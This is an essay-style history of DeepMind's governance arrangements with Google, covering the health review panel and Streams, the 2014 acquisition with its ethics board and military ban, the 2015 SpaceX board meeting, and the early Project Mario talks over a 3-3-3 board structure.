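The reviewers published their first report in July 2017, days after the regulator's ruling. A security firm they had hired found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity. Specialists recommended by the medical royal colleges liked the technology but thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it would be to introduce in a busy hospital. The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to do much more to address public fears about its links with Google.

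The reviewers called the Royal Free data the most important question they faced, but they were most cautious about it. They commissioned an opinion from the law firm Mills & Reeve, which concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and had broken neither its contract nor patients' confidence. The reviewers then wrote that the remaining issues were legal matters for the Royal Free, and that they would "not comment further on them". The lawyers' conclusion agreed with the regulator's. But the panel existed to hold DeepMind to a higher standard than the law, and it could have asked whether a decent company should accept 1.6 million people's records without checking that the patients knew, a question DeepMind came closer to answering in its own apology.

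### The 2018 report and Brin's objection

In its more ambitious second report, from June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles for judging the company every year, including reasonable profit, openness to staff who raise concerns, and support for competition. The panel also found that DeepMind Health was still deciding how to make money. The reviewers saw no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, but urged DeepMind to publish its intentions before people assumed the worst.

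The reviewers also asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if its parent company, Alphabet, ordered it to do something "which it has promised not to do today". Much of what they had praised went beyond what the law required, so a new chief executive or an impatient owner could end it. They recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments reliable even after a change of leadership, and specify exactly what data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet. DeepMind's website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The reviewers pointed out that a breast cancer project was about to use Google's cloud, and asked what "connected" meant.

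Google co-founder Sergey Brin objected to giving outsiders this kind of role. According to Mallaby, he thought they used such roles to build their own reputations. But Suleyman wrote in his foreword that DeepMind had set up the panel so that people would criticise the company in public.

Parts of the 2018 report fit Brin's view. The reviewers twice brought up Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a scandal that did not involve DeepMind. They offered their principles to any health technology company, "large or small", and covered subjects far from patient data, such as taxation and the living wage. An executive at Google could reasonably have felt that the reviewers were using a review of a kidney app to comment on the whole industry. The press also highlighted the criticism, as in BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018).

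Most of the panel's report does not read like the work of people seeking attention. The reviewers discussed whether nurses might start ignoring alerts, whether the Streams app worked with surgical gloves, and whether paying patient advisers in Marks & Spencer vouchers put poorer people at a disadvantage. They wrote that DeepMind was "setting a high standard" in making Streams easy to use correctly. They also said they did not believe the most damaging suspicion, that DeepMind had a hidden profit motive.

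Brin's objection is also weaker than it seems. Suleyman chose the reviewers because they had reputations to protect, and a reviewer who cares about looking independent has a reason to be both accurate and hard to please. The criticism should be judged by whether it was right and whether it did any good.

DeepMind did respond to the reviewers on smaller matters. They had complained in 2017 about its work with the public, and a year later they called this the area of "most radical transformation". DeepMind had set up a patient group, dealt with the security weaknesses and published more of its contracts. It had also redesigned some alerts so that staff could no longer clear them with an ambiguous yes or no. Dominic King, who led the health team, wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (2018) that such "robust challenges make us better". But the reviewers found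 that an explanation of DeepMind's relationship with Google was still conspicuously absent.

### Google absorbs the health team

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google. They called the move a major milestone and said that Google's scale would bring the app to patients around the world. The panel would close. According to DOTmed, DeepMind described it as a structure for a British entity and not the "right structure" for a global business. This was a weak reason, since the reviewers had written that June that their principles "should apply across the world". Google could have kept the panel and widened its membership.

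Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University who had long criticised the Royal Free agreement, called the move "trust demolition" in a post quoted in Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. She told another reporter that DeepMind's promise about Google had always been meaningless without a contract, according to an article BIIA reposted as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. But Huppert, by then the panel's former chair, said that the records remained under the hospitals' strict control and that this would not change.

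Huppert had a point about the records, and so did Powles about DeepMind's promise of independence. The hospitals' contracts still limited what anyone could do with the data, but nothing similar protected the promise, which is why the reviewers had asked DeepMind to find a way to secure it. Their main recommendation was correct, but DeepMind Health could not carry it out alone because it could not bind its owner.

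In April 2019 Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* said, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Google had discussed restructuring the panel before disbanding it. Members had reportedly questioned how much information they received, how much weight their recommendations carried and whether DeepMind could stay independent. The complaint about information is surprising because members had publicly described their access as "almost unfettered" in 2017. Google retired Streams in 2021, after Suleyman left DeepMind.

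## The 2014 sale to Google and its safety conditions

Suleyman's health panel could only make recommendations, because Google already owned DeepMind when he set it up. In 2013 the founders could still choose whether to sell and to whom, so they had a much better chance of putting limits on an owner. Most of the detail about how they used that chance comes from an excerpt from Mallaby's book, published in The Wall Street Journal in March 2026.

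### From Page's approach to the sale

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, approached DeepMind in June 2013. He was an unusual buyer because he already wanted what the founders were trying to build. *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a LessWrong discussion from the week of the sale, quotes him saying in 2007 that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence and to do it on a large scale". He thought a perfect search engine would need true AI to understand all the world's information. In 2012 Google had hired Ray Kurzweil, whose book had led Legg to pursue AGI.

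DeepMind and Google talked through the autumn. Facebook offered more money but, in Mallaby's account, showed little interest in how to govern the technology. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) cited a Forbes report that Facebook had tried and failed to buy DeepMind in December 2012. The year should probably be 2013, since Mallaby places Facebook's offer in the same months as the talks with Google.

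In December Google inspected DeepMind's code. DeepMind had no commercial product, so a buyer could examine little besides its code and staff. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, read some of the code and soon decided that the people who wrote it knew what they were doing. That month DeepMind's researchers released a paper on a program that had learned to play seven Atari games from screen images.

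Musk made a late attempt to stop the sale. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, he and the investor Luke Nosek called Hassabis, and Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Musk and Nosek could not put together a rival bid in time.

News of the sale came out on 26 January 2014. A Google spokeswoman confirmed it to the news agency AFP the next day but said the company was "not commenting beyond that for now", according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014).

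### What Google paid

Google did not announce a price, and news outlets reported different figures. The technology site Re/code put it at $400 million, a figure repeated in Reason's *Google To Buy AI Startup* (2014). AFP gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. The Guardian said it understood that Google had paid £400 million ($650 million), and corrected the price in its article that afternoon.

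Part of the confusion may come from someone swapping pounds and dollars when passing on the price. The lowest figure is $400 million and the highest is £400 million, which was roughly $660 million at the exchange rate then of about $1.65 to the pound.

The $500 million figure is probably a shortening of "more than $500 million", the price reported by The Information, the technology news site that also broke the story of the ethics board. The reported price is consistent with $650 million. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose Swiss laboratory Legg had trained, also wrote that Google had paid about $500 million.

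Later sources tend to give the higher price. The Times Magazine gives £400 million, and Suleyman's biography at the Berggruen Institute gives $650 million, which is about the same amount. The biography also calls the purchase Google's largest in Europe to date.

### What the founders asked for

The founders wanted an ethics and safety board that included people from outside both companies. In Suleyman's account, the board would have the final say on how the technology was deployed, rather than only advising executives. If it thought a DeepMind system was unsafe to use in a Google product, Google would have to leave the system out.

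Hassabis later told Mallaby that he had "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless". A trustless arrangement works even if the people in it don't trust each other. Page might be sympathetic, but he could change his mind or retire, and the founders expected to need protection for as long as it took to build AGI. The quotation appears in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), an essay by Turner, a research scientist who had just left the company.

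The idea of an ethics board may be older than the talks with Google. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled that DeepMind had been considering a board before the sale, and that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had spoken to the company about safety standards. This is one person's recollection, but it fits with what Legg had been saying since 2009. If it is right, the founders did not invent the board as a bargaining demand.

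Their second condition was a ban on military use. Hassabis told Steven Levy in January 2015 that it was a term of the acquisition, separate from the board. Turner quotes him as saying that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes".

A ban on weapons alone would have allowed intelligence uses, such as a program that searches intercepted phone calls. In June 2013, the month of Page's approach, Edward Snowden leaked documents that named Google as a source of data for American surveillance, which may be why the founders wanted intelligence work covered too. That December, while the sale was still under discussion, Google gave them another reason to worry about military work when it bought Boston Dynamics, a robotics company with contracts from the American military.

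Perrigo, writing for TIME in 2025, describes the pledge slightly differently, as covering "military or weapons purposes". When he asked Hassabis about a contract that had barred military use, Hassabis defended the company's later decision to drop the ban and did not dispute that the contract had existed. The ban is therefore better documented than the board's powers.

A ban is also simpler than a board, since nobody has to appoint members or call a meeting. But it is hard to decide what counts as technology "coming out of DeepMind". The phrase clearly covers a program written by DeepMind's staff, but it is less clear whether it covers a version that a Google team builds after reading one of DeepMind's published papers. No contract with Google could have stopped an arms manufacturer from building its own version the same way.

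The founders also asked to stay in London. Distance from Google's headquarters in California would help them keep control of hiring and daily work, but it could not make them independent. Re/code reported that DeepMind would work directly with Google's search team, under Dean.

### The bargaining

Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, called the terms "a huge problem". Google was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a company and was being asked to let other people decide how it could use what it had bought. Its directors answered to shareholders, who would want a return on the money. Google also already used machine learning in search and advertising. If DeepMind's methods spread into those products, an ethics board with power over DeepMind's technology might claim power over them as well.

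Harrison accepted the terms anyway. One likely reason is that Google was mainly buying people. Re/code's sources described the deal as largely a purchase of talent and said that Page had led it. A report in Ars Technica, quoted in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority To Determine How Google Is*, put DeepMind's staff at 50 to 75. At £400 million, Google was paying £5.3 million to £8 million per employee. Several had come from Schmidhuber's laboratory, and there were few researchers like them. If the founders felt cheated, they could leave, and some of the staff would probably follow.

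The two sides may also have disagreed about how much Google was giving up. Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If an executive at Google thought the chance was 5%, a promise to hand over control of AGI by that date would seem a tenth as large a concession to the executive as to Legg. Both could be pleased with the deal, since Legg would think he had won something valuable. This explanation doesn't work for a board with power over every use of AI, which would start to constrain Google as soon as DeepMind's work reached a product.

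In Mallaby's account, Suleyman also bluffed Google about DeepMind's backers, whose support was much less certain than a buyer might have supposed. The backers listed in Suleyman's Berggruen biography include Thiel's firm Founders Fund, Musk, the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing and the American private equity investor David Bonderman. But Thiel had stopped investing late in 2012, and the company had no product to bring in income.

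The founders could use Facebook's offer to push up the price by threatening to take the larger sum. The offer was much less useful for getting a board, because Google could point out that Facebook wasn't offering one. To hold out for the safety conditions, the founders needed Google to believe their bluff that they could refuse both buyers and carry on alone.

Nobody can tell how much the bluff mattered. Google might have agreed without it, because Page wanted the company and the conditions may have seemed remote. But if Harrison had known how weak DeepMind's finances were, he could have drawn out the talks until the founders needed the money.

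Turning down Facebook is some of the best evidence that the founders meant what they said about safety, since it cost them money. It isn't conclusive, because they had other reasons to prefer Google, including its enormous computing resources and a chief executive who shared their interest in AGI.

### Differing accounts of the agreement

Neither company has published the text of the agreement. At least four public descriptions of it have appeared, in 2014, 2015, 2019 and 2026, and they differ on points that determine whether the board had any real power.

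The Information was the first to report on the ethics board, on 26 January 2014. According to the report's key sentence, which a LessWrong reader copied out, DeepMind had pressed for the board, which would "devise rules" on what Google could and could not do with the technology. The sentence does not include any members' names or the consequences if Google broke a rule. Ars Technica made a stronger claim, that the board would "have the authority to determine" how Google could implement AI research. The Guardian wrote only that the board would make sure nobody abused the technology.

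Hodson's 2019 article in 1843 was the first to report a written contract, called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. According to his source, it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. Futurism's *Internal Safeguards*, a summary of the article, concluded that if Hassabis ever built AGI, it could stay with "him and his team" and never become an ordinary Google technology.

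That is a very different safeguard from the one Suleyman described to Mallaby. A board of outsiders with the last word would restrain both DeepMind and Google, while a board controlled by the founders would restrain only Google and leave three people in charge of a technology they themselves considered extremely dangerous.

Hassabis gave Levy a milder description in 2015, saying that the board was an "independent advisory committee" and part of the acquisition agreement.

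| Account | Members | Power over Google | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 2014 | not named | would "devise rules" | Google's use of the technology |
| Hassabis to Levy, 2015 | independent | advisory | responsible use of AI |
| Hodson, 2019 | all three founders, others not named | legal control | AGI, once someone built it |
| Mallaby, 2026 | some from outside | last say, in Suleyman's account | how AI was deployed |

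Some of these differences are easy to reconcile. A board could include all three founders and several outsiders, and the important question would be who had the majority. Isaacson adds that Page agreed to make Musk a member, which would fit with the outside seats. A contract could also give the board a binding vote on AGI and only an advisory role on everything else. Hassabis could then truthfully call it advisory in 2015, when there was no AGI to vote on.

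Suleyman's and Hodson's accounts are harder to reconcile on when the board's powers began. Under the contract Hodson describes, the board might have had nothing to decide for decades, and Google could have sold every product DeepMind made in the meantime without asking it. The outcome would also have depended on how the contract defined AGI and who decided that it had arrived. Legg and Hassabis still use the term to mean different things, so a dispute over the definition would have been quite likely.

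All three accounts have weaknesses. Hassabis was speaking only a year after the sale, but he worked for Google and had good reason to make the arrangement sound unthreatening. Hodson had only one source for the terms, and Suleyman was recalling a board he had championed more than a decade earlier.

Harrison's complaint gives some support to the stronger versions, since a negotiator would be unlikely to call a purely advisory committee a huge problem. But he may have been thinking mostly of the military ban, and he was reacting to what the founders asked for, which lawyers may have softened before anyone signed. Most plausibly, Google signed a real contract that had strong language about AGI but gave less control over ordinary products than Suleyman remembers.

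Even a strongly worded contract would have needed someone to enforce it. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind and could decide who ran it, so DeepMind was poorly placed to sue. The founders might have been able to sue if they had signed the contract personally, but they would have been suing their own employer over a harm that fell mostly on other people. The parties to a contract can also usually agree to change it, and the public, whom the board was supposed to protect, was not a party and could not read the terms.

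### Reactions in January 2014

The board got almost as much attention as the sale. Bosker (2014) confirmed The Information's story on 29 January in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction*, an article for The Huffington Post. Ethicists and computer scientists told her that the board should consider whether Google's AI projects were morally acceptable and write the ethical rules that the company's machines would follow. The second task is much harder, and is a version of the problem that people working on Friendly AI had struggled with for years.

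Patrick Lin, a philosopher who ran an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, said that an ethics board should merely raise issues that software designers might not think of, in a comment that Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* reproduces. Hassabis described a similar role a year later, and it is one that a company could easily accept.

In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) raised concerns about the secrecy and asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board. They noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December alone, and wondered whether it was building a robot army or just improving its search engine. They allowed that the story might be gossip filling a lack of information. Google could have answered many of these questions by publishing the board's remit.

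The board irritated some machine-learning researchers. One told Re/code that it smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that the field was a very long way from needing to think about the ethics of AI. A LessWrong reader pointed out that AI systems were already flying planes and driving trains. The researcher had a point about AGI, which nobody was close to building in 2014, but a board that waits until AGI exists has little time to learn about it.

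The people most worried about AGI were pleased but cautious. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, told its supporters that Legg took the risks "quite seriously" and was far from the only person at DeepMind who did. Its newsletter still described the ethics board as "rumored", although The Huffington Post had confirmed it. One LessWrong reader hoped that Google would slow AGI down by buying the start-ups and moving their programmers to self-driving cars.

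Others argued about who was qualified to judge the danger. One reader suggested that Google send its brightest staff to talk to MIRI for two weeks and then have each of them write a report. Another compared this to making physicists at CERN listen to an amateur who thought their collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The first reader replied that independent scientists had reviewed the collider's safety, and wished someone would do the same for AI. A board with well-informed outside members could have done such a review, provided it published its findings.

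Readers also worried about enforcement. In *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, another LessWrong discussion, one reader wrote that with "Google's army of lawyers" he wouldn't count on the board to control the company. He valued it as a way to get Page or Brin personally involved. Another thought that Brin was the one who cared about ethics and that the board wouldn't matter unless DeepMind joined Google X, the experimental division where Brin spent his time. Both were relying on the goodwill of particular people at Google, which Hassabis had hoped to avoid.

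A blog post at Harvard, *Google & DeepMind*, welcomed the board but said that society had to ask the ethical questions as well, because Google was bringing together leading people in robotics and AI behind closed doors. The post quoted Legg's 2011 warning about an arms race.

The LessWrong member who had interviewed Legg in 2011 wrote to ask him whether his opinion of the risks had changed and whether he could comment on the ethics board. Legg replied that DeepMind was not doing any media at the time.

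## What is known of the board's work, 2014 to 2017

Google agreed to the ethics and safety board in January 2014. Over the next three years DeepMind's founders spoke about it in public several times but never named a member. Accounts of a meeting of the board appeared later and are hard to reconcile with what the founders said during those years.

### The public statements

- 26 January 2014: The Information reports the board from a leak. The Huffington Post confirms the story three days later, but Google does not mention a board when it announces the sale.
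- Later in 2014: MIT Technology Review profiles Hassabis and reports that he is creating a board within Google, which gives 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* its headline.
- January 2015: Hassabis tells Levy that the board is an independent advisory committee.
- June 2015: Suleyman refuses to discuss the board's members, how Google chooses them or what powers they will have. "We will make it public in due course," he says in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*.
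- January 2016: A Guardian reporter asks Hassabis at a press conference about AlphaGo whether DeepMind will release any information about the board. He replies, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well."
- About 1 April 2016: MIT Technology Review describes an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Hassabis says he will probably disclose their names "shortly".
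- December 2016: Nature World News (2016) reports Suleyman as saying that year that the board will focus on fully general learning systems, and that the risks it had in view are decades away.
- January 2017: The Guardian reports that DeepMind has consistently refused to say who sits on the board or what it discusses, or to confirm that it has officially met.

The Guardian had questioned DeepMind and Google several times since the sale, but Hassabis's answer in January 2016 was the only one it ever got on the record, according to its article, part of which a blog reposted as *Deep Mind*. Hassabis also said that the board's discussions were confidential because it was "an internal board". He said its purpose for the moment was to educate its members and "bring everyone up to speed", and that nothing major had happened that would warrant an announcement.

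In a year, Hassabis went from calling the board independent to calling it internal. A committee inside Google could still have had independent members, but he never explained the change. The promises to name members were not kept.

Suleyman's 2016 remark also bears on the dispute over the board's purpose. He apparently described a body concerned with AGI, which is closer to the contract that Hodson reported. Ten years later he told Mallaby that the board was meant to have the final say on how Google deployed DeepMind's technology. Nature World News is a weak source for the 2016 remark, since it also presents two answers Suleyman gave in June 2015 as new. But Hassabis was saying much the same in spring 2016. He told MIT Technology Review that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethical advice when planning experiments, because "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about."

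He also said he was trying to set up a similar board outside Google, shared by several computing companies. That September, DeepMind, Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft launched something like it, the Partnership on AI. The Partnership named its members and published its principles, but it had no authority over what those companies built.

### The meeting at SpaceX

On 14 August 2015, a group met in a conference room outside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, call this the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board and cite three people familiar with it. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, calls the group a "safety council" and says it never met again. He lists Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and "a few others",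 and writes that Musk decided the council was basically bullshit. According to Mallaby, the meeting reached no conclusions.

The two 2023 accounts differ on the date of the board's first meeting. Isaacson gives no date, but his account implies that it came before Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015. Metz and colleagues give an exact day in August 2015. The August date is more likely, both because it is specific and because it fits the founders' statements. Hassabis was still setting up the board late in 2014, and Suleyman would say nothing about its members in June 2015. If August is right, Google took almost 19 months after the sale to hold the first meeting.

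### Why it failed

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and had fallen out over AI at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. According to Metz and colleagues, Page said that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best one winning. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. In Isaacson's version, Page also asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would just be the next stage of evolution.

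Everything known of Page's side comes from Musk or from guests at the party, and Page may only have meant to be provocative. But if he meant what they reported, he and Musk disagreed about more than how to keep AI safe. Members of a safety board can argue about whether a system is likely to replace humanity, but they can't get far if they disagree about whether that would be bad.

Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place the party in July 2015. If so, the board met about a month after the quarrel. Isaacson places the party in 2013, before the sale, which would mean that Google gave Musk a seat knowing that he and Page were at odds. Musk's testimony supports the later date. He told a court in April 2026 that his concerns had crystallised in a conversation with Page in 2015, and that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Fortune, 2026).

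Musk was suing OpenAI when he said this, and presenting the laboratory as a response to Page's carelessness helped him. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released through the lawsuit and by OpenAI, shows that Sam Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it would be better if Google didn't get there first. On 24 June Altman sent an outline of a new laboratory, including its mission and governance, and Musk agreed to all of it. If the party was in July, Page's insult came after Musk had agreed to the plan.

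The same emails show that Musk had agreed to the outline of a rival laboratory seven weeks before the SpaceX meeting, where he was to help oversee DeepMind. There is no sign that he told the others. To do its job, the board would have needed to see DeepMind's unpublished research and hear how close the company thought it was to AGI, information that would also have been useful to a competitor.

OpenAI was announced in December 2015, less than four months after the meeting. Lashinsky (2015) reported in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* that Hoffman was also funding it, so both known outsiders at the SpaceX meeting were now backing a competitor. That autumn Musk had pushed for OpenAI to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, testified in 2026 that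 Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in its early years, according to a Verge report reposted by Digitpatrox.

Musk's conflict of interest wasn't the only obstacle to agreement. He had put $5 million into DeepMind as a way to monitor it, Isaacson writes, and he lost that position when he failed to stop the sale to Google. Google's leaders wanted to use what they had bought. Hassabis needed Google's money and computers but also wanted limits on Google. Even if Musk had had no other plans, it's hard to see what these people could have agreed on in an afternoon.

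The board may also have had very little to do. If its authority covered only AGI, it had nothing to approve or refuse in August 2015. It could still have learned about the subject and agreed on its procedures, but only if its members were willing to meet again.

None of this explains why the board didn't carry on without Musk and Hoffman. Google could have replaced them with two people who had no stake in a rival. If Isaacson is right that the board never met again, Google either decided not to replace them or never got round to it. The founders may have had no way to make Google appoint replacements.

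### Whether this was the promised board

Metz and colleagues write that the founders made the sale conditional on an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee DeepMind's AGI technology. They say, without expressing doubt, that the people who met at SpaceX were that board. Isaacson's account fits this, since he says Page agreed to the council around the time of the sale. The presence of Musk and Hoffman also fits Suleyman's recollection that the founders wanted outsiders.

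The membership is a problem for this view. Everyone Isaacson names was a technology executive or investor, and none was an ethicist, though Hassabis was also a neuroscientist. Eight months later MIT Technology Review reported a board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. Musk and Hoffman were businesspeople, but they could hardly be described as members of an internal Google board, especially after they had funded OpenAI. In 2019 one of Hodson's sources said that all three founders "sit on the board", implying that it still existed.

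So the contract may have created an Ethics Board with power over AGI, made up partly or wholly of insiders, while the group that met at SpaceX was a separate council of prominent people that Page had agreed to try. If so, Musk would have been right to think the council had no power, and the contract would have been unaffected when the council stopped meeting.

Another possibility is that there was one board whose membership changed. In this version, the founders and Google first tried to fill it with famous outsiders, and when that failed, DeepMind put together a quieter group under the same name. This is a guess, but it seems to me to fit the dates best, because nobody described the members as philosophers and lawyers until after the SpaceX meeting.

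Under both explanations there was a second group of people, but nobody has identified any of its members. Neither Hodson nor the New York Times reporters, who spoke to more than 80 people, named a philosopher or lawyer who served. Non-disclosure agreements could explain some of this silence, but ten years is a long time for a whole committee to stay anonymous, particularly when several people who would know have left DeepMind and talked freely about other disputes with Google.

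### Making sense of the January 2016 reply

Hassabis replied five months after the SpaceX meeting and about six weeks after OpenAI's launch. If the SpaceX group was the only board there had ever been, he was right that it had "convened" but wrong that it was "progressing very well", because it had met once and settled nothing, and two of its members were now funding a competitor. It would also be odd to say that no "major" news had come out of it.

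Hassabis said the members were learning how DeepMind's systems worked. That answer makes much more sense if DeepMind had by then assembled an internal group, because philosophers and lawyers would need to learn this. Page and Schmidt had run a company full of machine-learning researchers for years and would have needed far less of it. Hassabis later told TIME that an internal ethics board had discussed whether to publish the Chinchilla paper in 2022, so DeepMind did eventually have such a body, but nothing connects it to the group he mentioned in 2016.

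A less flattering explanation is that he was describing what he hoped to have. DeepMind had begun talks with Google in 2015 about a different structure, including a new board. He could not easily tell journalists who had come to hear about Go that the old board had failed while he was asking his employer for a better one. "Progressing" could just about refer to those talks, though listeners had no way of knowing that.

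The evidence doesn't settle whether Hassabis misled the Guardian about the board's existence, but he does seem to have given a misleading impression of its progress. Even if a second group was meeting without trouble in London, the attempt to bring in outsiders had broken down, and the public had most reason to care about that part of the arrangement.

### The argument over secrecy

Hassabis justified the secrecy by saying that the board discussed confidential matters, which is a reasonable but limited point. Members reviewing unpublished research couldn't publish full minutes without revealing it. They would also be less willing to say that a colleague's project looked dangerous if they expected newspapers to report it. Legg had worried in 2011 that companies and governments would start an arms race once they began to panic about AGI, and a leaked warning from Google's own board could have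 encouraged one.

Anonymity may also protect a board's members, and a philosopher thinking of joining DeepMind's board might well have preferred it. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI and published the names of its eight members. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, 2023) notes that objections to some of them were so strong that Google shut the council down after a week.

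But in 2014 Google also set up a panel to advise it on the "right to be forgotten", a European rule that lets people ask search engines to remove some results about them. Google named the panel's members and opened its meetings to the public. Schmidt, who would later attend the SpaceX meeting, helped to lead the panel. Open meetings were easier for the panel because its subject involved few commercial secrets, but naming the members of DeepMind's board would not have revealed any research.

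When someone asked Suleyman in June 2015 why Google was keeping the board members' names from the public, he answered, "That's what I said to Larry," and added that he completely agreed with the criticism. He explained that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". That sounds more like Google's usual reluctance to tell outsiders its business than a judgement about what would make AI safer.

The case against secrecy is stronger because Hassabis had hoped for a safeguard that worked without anyone having to trust Google. If outsiders can't find out whether a board exists, they have to trust both Google and DeepMind. Meanwhile, DeepMind got some credit for the board, which its senior staff cited as one way the company was trying to "lead the way" on ethics.

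Secrecy also made it easy to let the board lapse. If Google had published the list of members in 2014 with Musk on it, reporters would have asked within days of his helping to launch OpenAI whether he was still a member and who would replace him. Google would have had to appoint somebody or admit that it hadn't. Instead, more than a year after OpenAI's launch, the Guardian was still asking whether the board had ever met.

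Public boards can also fail, but people notice when they do. Schuett gives the example of Axon, the Taser maker, which had an ethics board for its police technology. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. DeepMind's own health panel is a smaller example. Hodson found that one of its named members, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017 because he thought it was more window-dressing than real oversight. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, replied that members' freedom to speak openly made it more radical than Bracken had expected. Readers could compare the two accounts, which they can't do for the ethics board.

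DeepMind could have kept the board's discussions private and published nearly everything else. Large companies routinely do this with the audit committees that check their accounts. Alphabet, for example, publishes its audit committee's charter and the names of its members, but not their discussions.

### What a working board would have left behind

Schuett discusses five choices a company must make when designing an ethics board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process (including whether decisions bind the company), and resources. Each choice would normally leave some paperwork, even if the company kept it private at first.

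The simplest record would be a list of members with the dates they joined and left. It would show whether the SpaceX group and the internal group were the same board, and whether outsiders ever had a majority. The board's terms of reference would be more informative. They would have to define AGI, or name who decides that it has arrived, and specify whether the board had any authority before then. They should also specify how often the board met and who could call a meeting if Google didn't want one.

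The most important evidence of the board's work would be a record of its decisions, even if it never vetoed anything. In 2016 Google was using DeepMind's software to cut the energy needed to cool its data centres. If the board had the final say on deployment, as Suleyman remembers, someone should have asked it about this, and even a one-line approval would be good evidence that the process was real. If the board covered only AGI, a note that the software fell outside its remit would be enough. Even if it had only the more modest role that Patrick Lin suggested in a comment reproduced by Stanford CIS, raising issues that designers might miss, it would have produced a list of those issues.

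Neither company has published any of these documents. A news report on Google's 2019 council, quoted in a blog post about Piper's *Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, said the 2014 board was still a mystery. When Hodson sent DeepMind detailed questions about the agreement in 2019, it replied only that "ethics oversight and governance has been a priority for us from the earliest days."

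## Project Mario: the attempt to replace the board, 2015 to 2021

The ethics and safety board that Google promised in 2014 held its only known meeting at SpaceX in August 2015 and settled nothing. That year DeepMind's founders began asking for a stronger safeguard, a separate legal structure that would limit what Google could do with AGI. The effort, known inside DeepMind as Project Mario, lasted six years.

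Much of the detail comes from Mallaby (March 2026), an excerpt from *The Infinity Machine* in the magazine Colossus. Two other journalists support the general story. Dastin (2025) drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors for the Reuters investigation *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"*. Parmy Olson covered the talks for The Wall Street Journal and later wrote *Supremacy*, a book about the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI. The account of the proposed board seats and the money offered by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman comes only from Mallaby.

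### The 3-3-3 board

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, so that some of its businesses could operate outside Google. Three people told Dastin that Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be one of them. Google's self-driving car unit was about to make the same move and become Waymo. But Alphabet executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, argued that AI was too strategic to move out of Google, and that Waymo would have many kinds of customer while DeepMind had only Google.

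The argument about customers is somewhat persuasive. When one firm makes something that only one other firm buys, either can demand better terms by threatening to end the arrangement, and the usual way to prevent this is to put both under the same owner. An independent DeepMind could have withheld a method that Google's products relied on, and Google could have cut its payments, knowing that DeepMind had no other buyer.

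The executives told Hassabis that they would not consider a spin-off. But by the summer of 2016, according to Mallaby, the talks had produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal that the parties agree on before lawyers draft the contract. Under it, DeepMind would stay within Alphabet but have a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

A majority on a board of nine is five votes. If each group of three voted together, any two groups could outvote the third, so on paper all three would have equal power, although Alphabet was paying for everything. When DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, the side that won over two of the three independents would win the vote. The balance of power therefore depended on who chose the independents. Whichever side chose them could expect six friendly votes. If each side could veto the other's candidates,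 they would have to find three people they both trusted or leave the seats empty.

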